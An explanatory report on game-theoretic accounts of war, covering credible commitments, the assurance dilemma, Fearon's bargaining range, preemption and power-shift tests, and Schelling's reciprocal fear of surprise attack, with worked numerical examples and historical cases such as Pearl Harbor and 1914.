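# When signals of commitment provoke a first strike, and when commitments can be believed

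## What commitments and signals are, and how they can fail

A commitment is a pledge to do, or not to do, something later. States, companies and people make commitments to change what a rival does now. For example, a government announces that it will fight if its neighbor crosses the border, or promises to keep its missiles at home as long as the neighbor does the same. Because a pledge is easy to make without meaning it, governments often back it with a signal, which is any statement or act from which a rival can infer what they intend, such as moving troops, building weapons or spending money. They hope the rival will then leave them alone, but the pledge or the weapons can instead give the rival a reason to attack.

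In the spring of 1940 the United States Pacific Fleet sailed from California to Hawaii for exercises, and President Franklin Roosevelt kept it there. When its commander, Admiral James Richardson, asked why, the head of the Navy replied that it was there for its "deterrent effect" on a Japanese move into the East Indies, according to the National WWII Museum's *Solely a Bluff*. Richardson told Roosevelt that Japan's military government knew the fleet was undermanned and unready, and that bringing it home to fit out for war would look more serious. He also thought the deployment "a provocation and a vulnerability rather than a deterrent", according to *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*, an official Navy history (Cox 2021). Roosevelt relieved him of command in January 1941. In December Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet in harbor.

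The economist Thomas Schelling later wrote, in his foreword to a history of the attack, that the United States had forgotten "that a fine deterrent can make a superb target" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Schelling added that Japan would have called off the raid if the fleet had not been there. But Cox points out that American leaders expected their economic sanctions to lead to war with Japan in any case, so the fleet's presence explains where Japan attacked better than it explains why Japan attacked at all.

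### What a rival can believe

A commitment is credible if, when the time comes to act on it, keeping it will be in its maker's interest or breaking it will be impossible. A rational rival therefore judges a pledge by asking what its maker will want to do then. Suppose a state vows to go to war over any violation of its border, and a few drunken soldiers wander across. Nobody expects a war, however solemn the vow, because a war would harm the state far more than the trespass did.

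A commitment is worthless if the government that made it can cancel it by announcing that it no longer cares. This is why people who make commitments go to such trouble to limit their own freedom. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains that governments attach honor and reputation to a pledge to make it "manifestly hard to get out of on short notice". If a government backs out anyway, its rivals stop believing its other commitments too.

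Signals raise a different difficulty because a show of force usually fits more than one intention. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev observes that threats in a crisis carry little weight without some show of force. But a state that masses troops on a border may be demonstrating resolve or preparing to invade, depending on its type, meaning the private preferences that its rival has to guess. A restrained type arms because it is afraid, while an aggressive type arms because it wants its neighbor's land. The neighbor can't tell which type it faces unless the act is one that an aggressive type would lose too much by copying.

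A rival has to guess more than a side's preferences. *Causes of War*, a survey of the field by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), separates private information about preferences, such as how much a side minds losses from fighting, from private information about military capabilities, such as the quality of its weapons. Capabilities determine who would probably win, while preferences determine how each side feels about the possible results.

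Baliga and Sjöström also distinguish preemption from prevention, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Preemption is acting first because the other side is expected to act very soon, as when a state sees its rival fueling missiles and fires its own. Prevention is acting now because the other side is expected to be stronger later, as when a state thinks it would win a war today but lose one in ten years. Preemption makes sense only if a side believes it would do better by striking first than by being struck first, while prevention doesn't require that advantage. The fears behind them also call for different reassurance. A credible promise not to attack this month would calm a state that fears an imminent strike, but not one that is worried about the next decade.

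### Why a threat needs a promise

The threat "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes the assurance that Schelling attaches to it, "And if you stop I won't". If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and may have good reason to shoot first. Schelling argues that the same is true of states. An enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more incentive to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. Schelling's rule in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, is that pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behavior.

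Suppose a rival would gain 10 by advancing and lose 40 if struck. It thinks there is a 60% chance of a strike if it advances and a 10% chance if it holds back. Advancing is worth 10 − (0.6 × 40) = −14 and holding back is worth −(0.1 × 40) = −4, so the rival holds back. Now suppose the threatening side buys a weapon that is excellent for surprise attack, and the rival raises its estimates to 90% if it advances and 70% if it holds back. Advancing is now worth 10 − (0.9 × 40) = −26 and holding back is worth −(0.7 × 40) = −28, so the rival advances, even though it finds the threat more believable than before. In this example, the threat deters only if the rival thinks advancing raises the chance of a strike by more than 25 percentage points (10 divided by 40). The weapon cut that difference from 50 points to 20.

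Schelling (1960) had already warned of this effect in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He wrote that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies. A state therefore has to consider whether too great a capacity for surprise attack might lead the enemy to strike first to avoid losing his own forces. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the general problem the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible make the promise not to punish less credible.

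Textbook models of threats tend to end when the target gives in, because they assume that punishing a target that has complied would be pointless. Pauly adds a step in which the side that made the threat still chooses whether to punish after the target concedes. The target knows this before it decides, and it might expect punishment for several reasons. The threat may be cover for an attack that the other side has already decided on. The same sanctions may be tied to a second demand that the target has not met. Or an ally with larger demands may punish the target independently. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise treat a believable promise of restraint as a second requirement alongside a believable threat. They trace the promise's credibility to the threatening side's power and its reputation for restraint.

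How much does the missing promise matter in practice? Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded somewhere between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on who is counting. This is surprisingly low for so strong a country, but the figure can't settle the cause, since threats also fail because the target thinks they are a bluff or because they demand too much. A sharper illustration is the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers locked the files on about 230,000 computers and asked for $300 to $600 to release them. Nobody could doubt the threat. But the hackers gave victims little reason to think that paying would get the files back, and after a week about 300 had paid, just over one in a thousand. (Some of the others presumably had backups, or didn't care about the files.)

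Pauly reads the American oil embargo on Japan in the same way. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. In late August 1941 the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. The ambassador conceded more. In late November, when a deal again seemed close, Washington added ten demands. Tokyo concluded that the embargo would stay whatever Japan did, and chose war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decisions of a fanatical military government. Still, the embargo failed in a different way from the fleet, because Japan had every reason to take it seriously but, on this account, no reason to think that giving way would end it.

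The promise is easier to make when deterring a rival than when compelling one. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep a rival from starting something, from what he named "compellence", a threat meant to make the rival do something. A side that deters can dig in and wait, and each quiet day confirms that it doesn't shoot at people who stay back. A side that compels usually has to start inflicting pain and then promise to stop, and it has no such record to point to. A rival told to "go back a mile" may also wonder whether it will then be told to go back another. Pauly's detailed cases, of pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programs, all involve compellence, so they are less direct evidence about deterrence.

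### Two states and a prize

Neither a frightening signal nor a doubtful promise fully explains a war, because the two sides could always try to make a deal. A small example, used throughout the rest of this report, shows how much room for a deal there usually is.

Two states, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 1, such as a territory or a market. If they fight, each wins with probability 0.5, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Each state prefers any peaceful share above 0.4 to war, and B gets more than 0.4 only if A gets less than 0.6. Every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting, and this set of divisions is the bargaining range.

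The political scientist James Fearon proved the general result in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, here 0.2, so such a deal exists as long as war costs anything. This holds even when one side is much stronger. If A would win 80% of the time, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a side with little to gain from winning has a high *c* even if the fighting would do it little damage.

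The result rests on three assumptions. There is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side would rather toss a coin for the whole prize than take half of it for certain. And the prize can be divided. Fearon finds indivisible prizes a weak explanation for war, though he takes them more seriously than failures of the other two assumptions, since only one prince can sit on a throne. States can still pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns, and when they refuse to, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

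The same numbers can illustrate what makes a threat credible. Suppose A and B start with half each, and A announces that it will fight over any loss, however small. B then takes a sliver worth 0.05. If the odds in a war haven't changed, A can keep 0.45 in peace or expect 0.4 from fighting, so it lets the sliver go. B can keep taking slivers this way until A is down to 0.4. To protect the first sliver, A has to change its own incentives. If it has staked its reputation so publicly that it would lose a further 0.06 by backing down, giving way is worth only 0.39, and A will fight. B already has 0.5 and would get only 0.4 from a war, so it does better to leave the border alone.

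It isn't enough to explain a war between these two states by saying that one armed and frightened the other. If the state that armed foresaw the attack, Fearon asks, why didn't it offer a deal instead? If it didn't foresee the attack, why couldn't the two have talked? He finds two good explanations for why they would still fight.

One is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If each state privately expects to win 70% of the time, each will insist on at least 0.6, so their demands will total at least 1.2 when the prize is worth only 1. They can't resolve this just by talking, because each gains by sounding stronger than it is.

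The other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides know of a deal they prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather both live than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. When striking first gives a large enough advantage, states are in the same position, and there is no division of the prize that they could trust each other to keep.

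Anyone making a commitment, or judging a rival's, can ask these questions in order. Does acting first give an advantage? If it does, or if either side thinks so, how much will each side's fear of attack increase the other's? How will the rival interpret a signal sent amid that fear? Which commitment would the rival believe, given what the side making it will want to do later? And how can each side check that the other is keeping its commitment?

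## Working out whether it pays to strike first

A commitment problem can lead two states to fight even when they know everything about each other's strength and preferences. There are two tests for whether they face one. One compares the advantage of attacking first with the losses from war. The other compares a war today with the peace a state would have to accept later, once it has become weaker.

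### The preemption test

So far A and B have each had a 0.5 chance of winning, whoever started the war. Now suppose that surprise helps, so that A wins with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and with a lower probability *p*<sub>s</sub> if B does. Nobody can stop A from attacking, so A will keep the peace only if its share is worth at least as much as an attack, which is worth *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B would win with probability 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> by striking first, so B will keep the peace only if its own share is worth at least 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>. That leaves at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> for A. Some division satisfies both states only if

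*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Under Fearon's preemption condition, a peaceful division can last only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than the two sides' combined war costs.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.55 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. Each state now needs at least 0.45 to leave the other alone, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55. If the chances are 0.65 and 0.35 instead, each state needs at least 0.55. The two demands add up to 1.1, and no division of a prize worth 1 can meet them.

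The two states are now in the same position as the gunslingers. Each gets 0.5 from an even split and 0.4 from a war in which both attack at once. If one attacks while the other keeps its word, the attacker gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.25. Each state therefore does better to attack, whatever it expects the other to do. The two states will face each other again next year, but Fearon points out that the threat of later retaliation, which supports many kinds of cooperation, fails here because the side that trusted the other may no longer exist.

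Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applies similar reasoning to indivisible prizes, such as a throne. The rivals could always agree to a lottery. Two evenly matched princes could toss a coin, which would give each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the cost of fighting. But the loser of the toss would then have to choose between accepting nothing and fighting, which is worth 0.4 to him. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

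A weapon can favor the attacker without creating a problem of this kind. Suppose a new weapon cuts the cost of attacking from 0.1 to 0.02 without changing who wins. Each state would then attack if its share fell below 0.48, so the range narrows to 0.48–0.52. It doesn't disappear as long as attacking has some cost. A weapon can also make stalemate less likely and both total victory and total defeat more likely. Fearon argues that this might even make war rarer, because a state that cares above all about survival will find fighting more dangerous.

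A dispute can also fail the test without any change in weapons, because each side's cost of war is measured as a share of the prize. If the prize doubles in value while the damage from war stays the same, each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A first-strike advantage of 0.10, which used to leave a range of acceptable splits, now leaves only an even split. A secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and punish the attacker, has the opposite effect because it raises the cost of attacking.

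### Why a small advantage still matters

In the example, a first-strike advantage of 0.10 doesn't cause a war by itself, but it means a smaller additional problem can cause one. Suppose each state overrates its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Without the advantage, each would demand a share of at least 0.46, so an even split would satisfy both. With it, each expects to win 61% of the time by attacking and demands at least 0.51. No split can satisfy both, so they fight.

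Awkward geography can do the same. Suppose the only border either side can defend is a river, which would give A 0.58 of the prize and B 0.42. B would accept the river if there were no advantage to striking first, but the advantage raises the share B needs to 0.45, so it would attack.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually contribute to war by reducing the room for a settlement. In July 1914, European leaders apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first. Yet they had been at peace with the same military technology, and during the crisis they didn't worry about striking first until quite late. Even then, they had to weigh the military advantage against the political disadvantages of being the attacker. On Fearon's reading, the perceived advantage left so little room for a settlement that relatively few signals of intent were enough to commit both sides to war.

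The test also assumes that each state knows the other's preferences. With chances of 0.55 and 0.45 and an even split, A prefers peace if it expects B to hold back. But if A expects B to attack, it prefers to attack too, because it gets 0.4 by attacking and 0.35 by holding back. A state that isn't sure what its rival wants may therefore attack out of fear even when the preemption condition holds.

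### The power-shift test

To see when an expected decline makes a preventive war worthwhile, suppose the prize yields 1 every year instead of once. A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> this year and *p*<sub>2</sub> from next year on. War reduces A's benefits by *c* every year, including the first. A discounts future benefits by a factor *d* per year. When *d* is 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and a benefit of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 10, or 1/(1 − *d*).

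If A fights now, it can expect (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*)/(1 − *d*). If it waits, the most that B can do to buy it off this year is to hand over the whole prize, worth 1. Next year B will be stronger. Assume that it will then concede only what A could win by war, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*)/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* and collecting terms shows that A fights if

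*p*<sub>1</sub> − *d* · *p*<sub>2</sub> > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

With *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold on the right is 0.11. If A's chance is going to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the left side is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, and A fights. If its chance is going to fall only to 0.58, the left side is 0.6 − 0.522 = 0.078, and A waits. The break-even point is a fall of between 5 and 6 percentage points. (Fearon's own version has a war cost that each side pays only once. That lowers the threshold to 0.101 and doesn't change either result.)

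Fearon stresses that a declining state such as A fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded.

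A can have reason to strike first even if it doesn't think B is greedy or dishonest. B would gladly promise today to be generous next year, since it doesn't want a war while it is weak. But next year B will be able to demand more, and A will have no good way to refuse. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Fearon suggests that Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but that the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so the fear mainly made them more willing to risk war.

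One kind of concession can help. B may have good reason to give up part of its new strength, and not just part of the prize, if it can do so reliably. Fearon interprets an old practice of European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

### How much will the stronger state concede?

The result depends heavily on the assumption that B will later concede only what A could win by war, which leaves B with all of the costs that both sides save by avoiding war. Powell instead works out the most that B, the rising state, could credibly promise A, which is everything except what B could win by fighting. If A still prefers war to that, no credible promise can keep the peace.

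In the example, B's chance of winning next year is 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>, so fighting would give it 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1 a year. B could therefore leave A as much as *p*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1 a year, instead of *p*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1. The table shows what fighting and waiting are worth to A when A's chance of winning this year is 0.6. In both columns for waiting, B hands over the whole prize this year.

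| A's chance from next year | Fight now | Wait, if B later concedes the minimum | Wait, if B later concedes the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 5.0 | 5.32 | 7.12 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.80 | 4.60 |

A fall to 0.58 does not lead to war under either assumption, and a fall to 0.30 leads to war under both. A fall to 0.50 leads to war only if B will keep the savings from peace for itself. On the generous assumption, A would fight only if its chance dropped below about 0.34. The derivation therefore agrees with Powell's on how the mechanism works, but applying it to a real case requires judging who will have more bargaining power later, because the answer depends on that judgment for a wide range of shifts.

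Patience makes the difference even larger. As *d* approaches 1, having the whole prize for one year matters very little compared with the years that follow. Almost any permanent decline is then enough for war if B will concede only the minimum, but the decline has to exceed the total cost of war, here 0.2, if B will concede the maximum.

Krainin (2015) finds that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. Suppose A is very patient, with *d* = 0.99, and its chance of winning a war will fall by 5 points a year for ten years, from 0.6 to 0.1. If only the next year's fall mattered, B could easily offer enough to keep A from fighting. But a war now is worth 0.5 a year to A. Even if B handed over the entire prize for ten years and then conceded the most it believably could ever after, A would average only about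 0.28 a year. B therefore has no believable offer that keeps the peace for good, although A might accept several years of concessions before it attacks.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

The generous version of the power-shift test for patient states, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, has the same form as the condition for preemptive war, because a first-strike advantage is a power shift that happens as soon as one side decides to wait. Powell explains that when A bargains instead of attacking, it gives B the opportunity to strike first, and A's chance of winning drops from *p*<sub>f</sub> to *p*<sub>s</sub>. With chances of 0.65 and 0.35, the drop is 30 percentage points.

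Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Suppose A holds 0.65 of the prize and each side would win a war half the time. B holds 0.35 but expects 0.4 from war, so it will fight unless A gives it another 0.05. If A gives up ordinary farmland, the odds in a war don't change. A keeps 0.6 this year and at worst 0.4 a year after that. With *d* back at 0.9, this is worth at least 4.2 to A, while war is worth 4, so A gives up the land.

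Now suppose the land is a ridge that commands the border, and without it A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Giving up the ridge is worth only 1.5 to A if B later concedes the minimum, and only 3.3 if B concedes the maximum, so A fights over land that is worth just 0.05 in itself. Fearon gives a similar account of the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the islands to press them for more.

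Fearon proved in 1996, as Powell reports, that the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the odds only a little. The stronger bargainer gains a little at a time, and each demand is just small enough for the other side to accept. War requires a ridge, a river or some other feature that changes the odds abruptly. How large that jump must be depends again on who keeps the savings from peace. If the dissatisfied state keeps them all, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states. If its rival keeps them, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points, according to Powell's formula.

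A large and rapid shift in what each side could win by fighting thus underlies three very different situations. Someone using Powell's account to judge a dispute can therefore look for that shift without first deciding what kind of war the dispute might become. But Powell also describes a separate mechanism, in which war can start without a shift in power because peace is too expensive. Suppose A and B each have half the prize but must spend 0.12 a year on weapons to deter the other. Peace is then worth 0.38 to each, while a war that might remove the rival for good is worth 0.4. President Dwight Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

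### When the rival chooses to grow stronger

The power-shift test takes A's decline as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) objects that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power, which a rival can deter. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, illustrates the difference. The Japanese and German economies rose quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but neither country chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

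Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and holds 0.6 of the prize, leaving 0.4 for B. B could build a weapon, at a one-time cost of 0.2, that would cut A's chance to 0.5 from next year. If A sees the work in progress, it will attack, because a drop that large leads to war when B will concede only the minimum later. The war would give B 0.3 a year, worth 3, less the 0.2 spent on the weapon, while leaving things as they are is worth 4. So B doesn't build the weapon, and A has no reason to attack. This is why Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when each side can see perfectly what the other is building.

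If B can build the weapon in secret, it can then demand 0.6 a year, since A would accept as little as 0.4. A successful secret program is worth 5.6 to B and a discovered one 2.8, so B will build if it puts the risk of discovery below about 57%. A knows that B has this incentive. Waiting is worth 6 to A if B is innocent but only 4.2 if B is secretly building, and war now is worth 5. A will therefore attack once it thinks the chance that B is building is above about 56%, and it may attack a state that has built nothing. As Debs and Monteiro put it, states may strike preventively "even without conclusive evidence of militarization".

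This reply means that what to look for depends on the source of the power shift. If the shift comes from economic growth, the main questions are how large and fast it will be. If it comes from a weapons program, war requires both a large shift and uncertainty about whether the program exists. But A's threat works only against shifts big enough to be worth a war, so B could openly build a weapon that cut A's chance to 0.58, and might later build another. As with any threat, B also has to believe that A will hold back if B complies.

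### What to estimate, and the usual errors

In a real dispute, it makes sense to start with the cost of war to each side relative to the stakes, because the other estimates have to be compared with it. The next step is to estimate how much each side's chance of winning would rise if it attacked first and fall if the other side did. It also matters how far and how quickly those chances will shift over the coming years, and whether the shift will last. For a shift that is still to come, the other things to assess are who will have more bargaining power later, how much each side cares about the future, and whether the shift depends on a decision the other side can see.

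People often confuse a power imbalance with a power shift. A much stronger rival gives a weaker state no reason to attack now if the rival's advantage isn't growing. A rival whose chance of winning a war is about to rise from 40% to 50% may be much more dangerous. Strength is also relative, so a state whose army grows every year is still declining if its rival's army is growing faster.

Another error is to measure the power states ended up with rather than the power their leaders expected, which was all they could act on. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main difficulty in testing the theory with data. Leaders' expectations are also uncertain. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes that states estimate power shifts from past and present capabilities, rather than foreseeing them as in standard models, and finds that those models predict too much war.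 In the example, a state that sees an even chance of a ten-point fall or no change should expect an average fall of five points, which is just too small to fight over. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, because doubt about how fast a rival will grow can make waiting more attractive even though doubt about whether it is hiding a weapon can make waiting more dangerous.

Mistaken expectations can cause a war as easily as correct ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people, won't allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. A state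 might attack because it fears that its rival is about to gain this ability, even if no state can gain it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider the temptation to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself.

Finally, the tests treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose war may not share its costs and benefits equally. Powell shows how this can close the bargaining range. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Whoever governs A keeps 80% of what A gets, and the opposition receives the rest. The present government has a 40% chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. It therefore expects to receive 44% of what A gets in peace and 74% of what A gets by winning. As a result, it won't accept less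 than about 67% of the prize, while B would rather fight than let A have more than 60%. The government goes to war, although A as a whole would be better off accepting half the prize.

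## How fear of attack feeds on itself

Two states can pass Fearon's preemption test and still fight because neither trusts the other to hold back. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational sides that understand their predicament. His example was a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, and each of these thoughts is a reason to shoot first.

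If each side is slightly tempted to shoot first, it seems that the temptation could grow with every round of guessing what the other will do, until both shoot. Schelling asked whether careful reasoning makes it grow. He accepted that the idea could be dangerous even if it was wrong, because people who think a situation is bound to explode may act on that belief.

### How much risk a peaceful side will accept

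The man and the burglar are in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to act if the other acts. The table gives one set of payoffs for A, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4 | 0 |
| A strikes | 3 | 1 |

If A thinks B will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) to A and striking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below one half, because striking lowers A's payoff by 1 if B would have waited and raises it by 1 if B was going to strike.

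Now suppose a surprise attack would destroy most of A's forces, so that being struck while waiting is worth −4 instead of 0. If B was going to strike, striking first leaves A better off by 5, so the limit falls to one sixth. A still most prefers that both sides wait, but it will attack at a much lower level of suspicion.

Schelling supposed that each side had some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, an accident or a mistake about what it wants, and that both sides knew these chances. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, being surprised at −*h* and simultaneous attack at 0. A side then does better to wait if its rival's chance of attacking is below 1 − *h*. Schelling used 0.5 for *h*, which makes the limit one half, as in the table.

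Schelling found that mutual fear in this game either adds nothing to the chance of attack or makes attack certain. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, neither has a reason to strike, and each can work out that the other has no reason either, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. But if B's chance of attacking by mistake is 51%, A will strike to protect itself, B will foresee this, and both will attack for certain, even if A's own chance of a mistake is zero. Schelling got the same result when he let the two sides move in turn.

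This means a side can gain by being worse at surprise attacks. Suppose B has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake. A can expect 1.6 from waiting and 1.8 from striking, so it would strike. B knows this and strikes too, which leaves A with 1. If A had no means of surprise, attacking would start a war on equal terms, worth 1 whatever B did. A would wait, B would have no reason to fear A, and A could expect 1.6. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

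### Where fear does multiply

Fear grows by stages when a side reacts to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack, instead of choosing between attacking and waiting. For example, a nervous man with a gun who confronts a burglar is more likely to fire by accident if the burglar is afraid, and this danger frightens the burglar further. Schelling attributed this more to physiology than to reasoning, but he found two ways it can happen to rational sides.

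In one case, a council votes on whether to attack. Its members may differ in how much danger would persuade them, and the result may depend on who is absent that day. As the danger rises, more members favor attacking and a majority becomes more likely.

The other is an imperfect warning system, which can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse. Without better equipment, a side can reduce the risk of missing an attack only by responding to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. A worried side has good reason to accept more false alarms, but this makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has good reason to do the same.

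Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of launching by mistake, and its chance of launching rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 2%. If they rise by 0.9 points instead, they settle at 10%. If they rise by a full point or more, they keep rising until one side attacks.

Both sides would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive, but neither wants to do so alone. An agreement would also be hard to check, because it would depend on how long an officer waits for confirmation in an emergency. Schelling therefore suggested changes that a rival can see, such as forces that are poor at surprise attack, or better warning equipment, which the richer side might buy for the poorer one. A third party makes even these changes harder. Two armed watchmen patrolling the same building would each be safer from the other if both were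 slower to shoot, but they would then be more vulnerable to burglars.

### How a small doubt becomes a certain war

Schelling's all-or-nothing result assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack. Usually each side has to guess the other's type. Suppose that each side in the table also has a hidden extra gain from striking, such as the domestic popularity of a war. The gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.05, and each side knows only its own. A side now strikes if its hidden gain is more than 1 − 2*p*.

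A side whose gain is above 1 will strike even if it is sure that its rival will wait. About 5% of possible sides (0.05/1.05) are like this. Every side can work this out, so each expects at least about a 5% chance of attack. That leads some sides to strike that would have waited if they were sure their rival would, which gives others a reason to strike too.

| Expected chance of attack | Hidden gain above which a side strikes | Share that strikes |
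|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 14% | 0.72 | 31% |
| 31% | 0.38 | 64% |
| 64% | below 0 | everyone |

These are steps in reasoning, so they can all happen before anyone moves a soldier. Two sides drawn at random always fight, even though about 91% of the time both would have preferred mutual waiting to any other outcome. The process can start even when aggressors are rarer. If the largest possible gain were 1.001, only about one side in a thousand would strike whatever the other side did, but the reasoning would reach everyone in nine more rounds. If the largest gain were below 1, nobody would be certain to strike and mutual waiting could last.

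Suppose that a side struck while waiting still gets 1.5, because its forces are well protected and it avoids the blame for starting the war. The same 5% strike whatever happens, but the share that strikes levels off at about 9%. Each extra percentage point of expected danger adds only about half a point to that share, so the increases get smaller, whereas in the original version it adds about 1.9 points and they get larger. Almost half of all sides have a hidden gain below 0.5, so they will wait even if they are sure that an attack is coming. With weaker protection, where a side struck while waiting gets 1.1, about a third would strike.

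Baliga and Sjöström call this process the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that even decent people must be on their guard because they can't tell who is wicked. They prove that war can be certain even if aggressors are extremely rare, provided there is enough uncertainty about types and no type would always wait. They had shown in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that a small chance that a state always prefers to arm can similarly make an arms race certain.

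This answers Schelling's question differently from his model of known risks. The sides are rational in both models, but hidden motives can turn a very small danger into a certainty. The result depends on people following several rounds of reasoning and expecting their rivals to do the same, which is a lot to expect. It also depends on how the motives are distributed. If each side had a 5% chance of a hidden gain above 1 and otherwise had a gain of 0, the peaceful sides would face a 5% risk and keep waiting.

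### Talk that calms and talk that inflames

Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can prevent an attack, even though an aggressor can claim to be peaceful without penalty, because different types want different things from a conversation. They describe three types. A very tough side will arm or attack in any case and wants its rival to be defenseless. A normal side has little wish to attack and mainly wants its rival not to attack. A fairly tough side prefers to do whatever its rival does, so they point out that it has the most to gain from finding out what that will be.

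In this result, normal and very tough sides both send a friendly message. Fairly tough sides send a tough one because it helps them match their rival's action. When two normal sides exchange friendly messages, both hold back.

Suppose that 2% of sides are very tough, 38% are fairly tough and 60% are normal. Without communication, a normal side that expects fairly tough sides to strike faces a 40% chance of attack. After a friendly message, the rival must be either normal or very tough, and the chance that it is very tough is 2/62, or about 3%. If the payoff from being struck while waiting is −4, a normal side prefers to wait when the chance of attack is below one sixth, so the message changes its decision from striking to waiting.

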